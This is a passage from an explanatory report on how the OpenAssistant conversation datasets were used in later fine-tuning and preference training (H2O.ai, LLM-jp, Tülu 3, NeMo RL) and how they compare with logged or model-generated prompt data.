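−log σ(s(A) − s(B)).

This has the same form as the loss for a reward model, but the score s comes from the chat model itself. The score is a constant, β, times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability of writing the reply and its probability before this training. H2O.ai set β to 0.2 in its first round of DPO. If training makes A twice as likely and B half as likely, the difference in scores is 0.2 × (ln 2 − ln ½), or about 0.28, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.56.

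The first round used three datasets of model-written replies. The last round used only OASST2, with about 5,000 pairs from its English conversations. Where a message had several ranked replies, the team paired the best with the worst and ignored those in between. Singer and colleagues give no scores from before and after this round, so its effect is unknown.

LLM-jp, a Japanese research collaboration that builds open language models, relied on OASST2 more heavily. *LLM-jp* (2024) lists the data for version 2.0 of the group's 13-billion-parameter chat model, released in April 2024. The data includes 32,702 English examples from OASST2 and a Japanese machine translation of each, which together make up 44 percent of about 147,800 examples. OASST1, also in both languages, supplies another 29 percent. Since OASST2 continues OASST1, many conversations probably appear twice in each language, so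 the two datasets likely contribute less variety than their combined 73 percent suggests.

The new model had a win rate of 65.9 percent against an older OpenAI model on a test of open-ended Japanese questions, up from 60.0 percent for its predecessor. But LLM-jp had also changed the base model and added other data, so OASST2 may have contributed little to the improvement.

In the group's safety test, human raters judged that a version trained without dedicated safety data gave unsafe replies to 42 of 61 prompts. Adding fewer than a thousand Japanese safety examples reduced this to 32. OpenAssistant's guidelines had told volunteers not to write prompts that the assistant would have to refuse, so a model trained mainly on their conversations would have had few refusals to learn from.

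OASST2 stayed in use in Japan for at least a while. A catalogue of Japanese models on Ecosyste.ms lists both OpenAssistant releases among the tuning data for a later LLM-jp model with 172 billion parameters. In May 2024 another group, GENIAC Team Ozaki, uploaded *oasst2-33k-ja_reformatted*, a reformatted copy of the Japanese translation, but the upload does not show that anyone trained a model on it.

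### OASST1 as the more common choice

Many developers and researchers kept using the first release, OASST1, after OASST2 came out. One example is the training mixture for Tülu 3, a family of open chat models from the Allen Institute for AI. *DYNAMIXSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mixture contains about 930,000 examples from 19 datasets. About 7,000 of them, or 0.8 percent, come from OpenAssistant, all from OASST1.

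OpenAssistant's data made up a much larger share of the training examples for the project's own models. OASST1 supplied 29,899 of about 88,400 examples, or 34 percent, for the mixed version of Falcon that *OpenAssistant Conversations* describes.

Giving small datasets more weight does not necessarily help. Shin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Tülu 3 mixture. When they sampled each dataset in proportion to its size, the model averaged 61.6 over ten benchmarks. When they sampled equally from all 19 datasets, which would raise OpenAssistant's share to about 5 percent, the average fell to 56.7. They changed every dataset's weight at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop, if any, came from OpenAssistant's larger share.

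NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* (2025), part of its NeMo RL training library, also uses the first release directly, downloading the full OASST1 export of 12 April 2023. It splits every conversation tree into its full threads, adds an opening instruction to be helpful and polite, and drops prompts that nobody answered. It doesn't check whether a message passed review or how volunteers ranked it, so a developer who uses it unchanged gets the weak replies along with the good ones.

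Researchers use OASST1 as a sample of how people write to chatbots. In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) catalogued 129 public datasets and analysed seven in detail, including OASST1, from which they kept 22,079 English prompts.

It is sometimes hard to tell which release a team used. *ReSURE* (2025), a study of training on long conversations, gives OASST1's message count when describing OpenAssistant but lists a volume of 135,600, close to the size of OASST2's ready file. OASST2 has no paper of its own, so its users tend to cite the OASST1 paper, and citation counts don't distinguish the two releases.

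### Human prompts with model-written replies

OpenAssistant asked people to write both sides of a conversation. Developers now more often take prompts from people and replies from models. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 existing datasets. Only OASST2 and Dolly have human-written replies. Dolly is a set of 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks.

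Ma and colleagues tested whether the prompts still need to come from people. They took 453,889 prompts from a log of real conversations with chatbots and had a large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, write new replies. They then trained smaller models on these prompts and replies and compared them with models trained on Magpie, a family of datasets in which a language model writes both the prompts and the replies. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 10.

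The human prompts gave better results for three of the four models. With Llama 3.1 8B, human prompts scored 6.82 and the best Magpie dataset scored 6.40. Human prompts also scored higher, 6.20 to 5.61, when both datasets had 49,052 examples and the same model had written the replies. The fourth model, OLMo 2, did better with Magpie, 6.85 to 6.49.

The replies mattered even more. When the team kept the log's original replies, from 2023 chatbots, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 4.15, even with the best reply chosen for each prompt. The team did not test human-written replies. But OASST2's replies also date from 2023, and volunteers wrote them quickly and without pay, so they would probably compare poorly with a much newer model's. OASST2's prompts may be more useful today than its replies, and the licence allows anyone to generate new replies to them.

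However, logs provide far more prompts, apparently of a similar kind. Among the seven datasets that Zhang and colleagues analysed, OASST1's vocabulary was closest to that of ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and the two were equally varied in meaning. ShareGPT yielded 181,577 usable prompts, about eight times as many as OASST1.

The AI company Reflection used logged prompts in this way for Beam, its first open-weight model, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It began with heavily filtered prompts from WildChat, a log of real user queries up to August 2025. Models then played both the user and the assistant in conversations of up to 32 turns. Multi-turn conversations make up 15 percent of the examples and a quarter of the text in Beam's fine-tuning data for helpfulness and safety. Reflection allowed at most three copies of the same prompt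 in each group of similar conversations, and it removed conversations with non-English text because the model was mainly for English speakers.

### What people still choose such data for

Licensing is one reason to choose OpenAssistant's data. LLM-jp chose OASST1 and Dolly for its first chat model because they were widely used and had suitable licences. A commenter on GitHub overstated the case by calling OpenAssistant's "the most ethical dataset in existence" on the grounds that people had knowingly contributed all of it. Some volunteers pasted in text from ChatGPT, and moderators did not catch all of it. Still, a developer who wants to avoid scraped text or the output of commercial models has few alternatives.

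OASST2's branching structure is also rare. Only two of the 129 datasets in the catalogue by Zhang and colleagues consist mainly of conversation trees, and only 16 have rankings, ratings or similar signals that developers could use for preference training. H2O.ai used OASST2 this way in its last round of DPO.

The case for using OASST2 for its languages is weaker. LLM-jp called it an English dataset and translated the English part, although more than half of the ready messages are in other languages. Developers who want human-written text in many languages can also use the Aya Dataset, which has 204,000 pairs of prompts and replies in 65 languages. The small European model in *MiniLingua* (2025) uses Aya, other public datasets and examples generated by GPT-4o. OASST2's ready file covers only 28 languages, but it has whole conversations, including many in Spanish and Russian.

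Translation can replace some of this work. Ma and colleagues found that models trained on translated Japanese prompts learned to follow instructions in Japanese but did worse on questions about Japanese culture. For smaller languages, developers often have to rely on translation. *BYOL* (2026), a project to adapt models to Chichewa and Māori, found no large human-written instruction dataset for either language (Aya has 688 examples in Chichewa), so the team used mostly translations.
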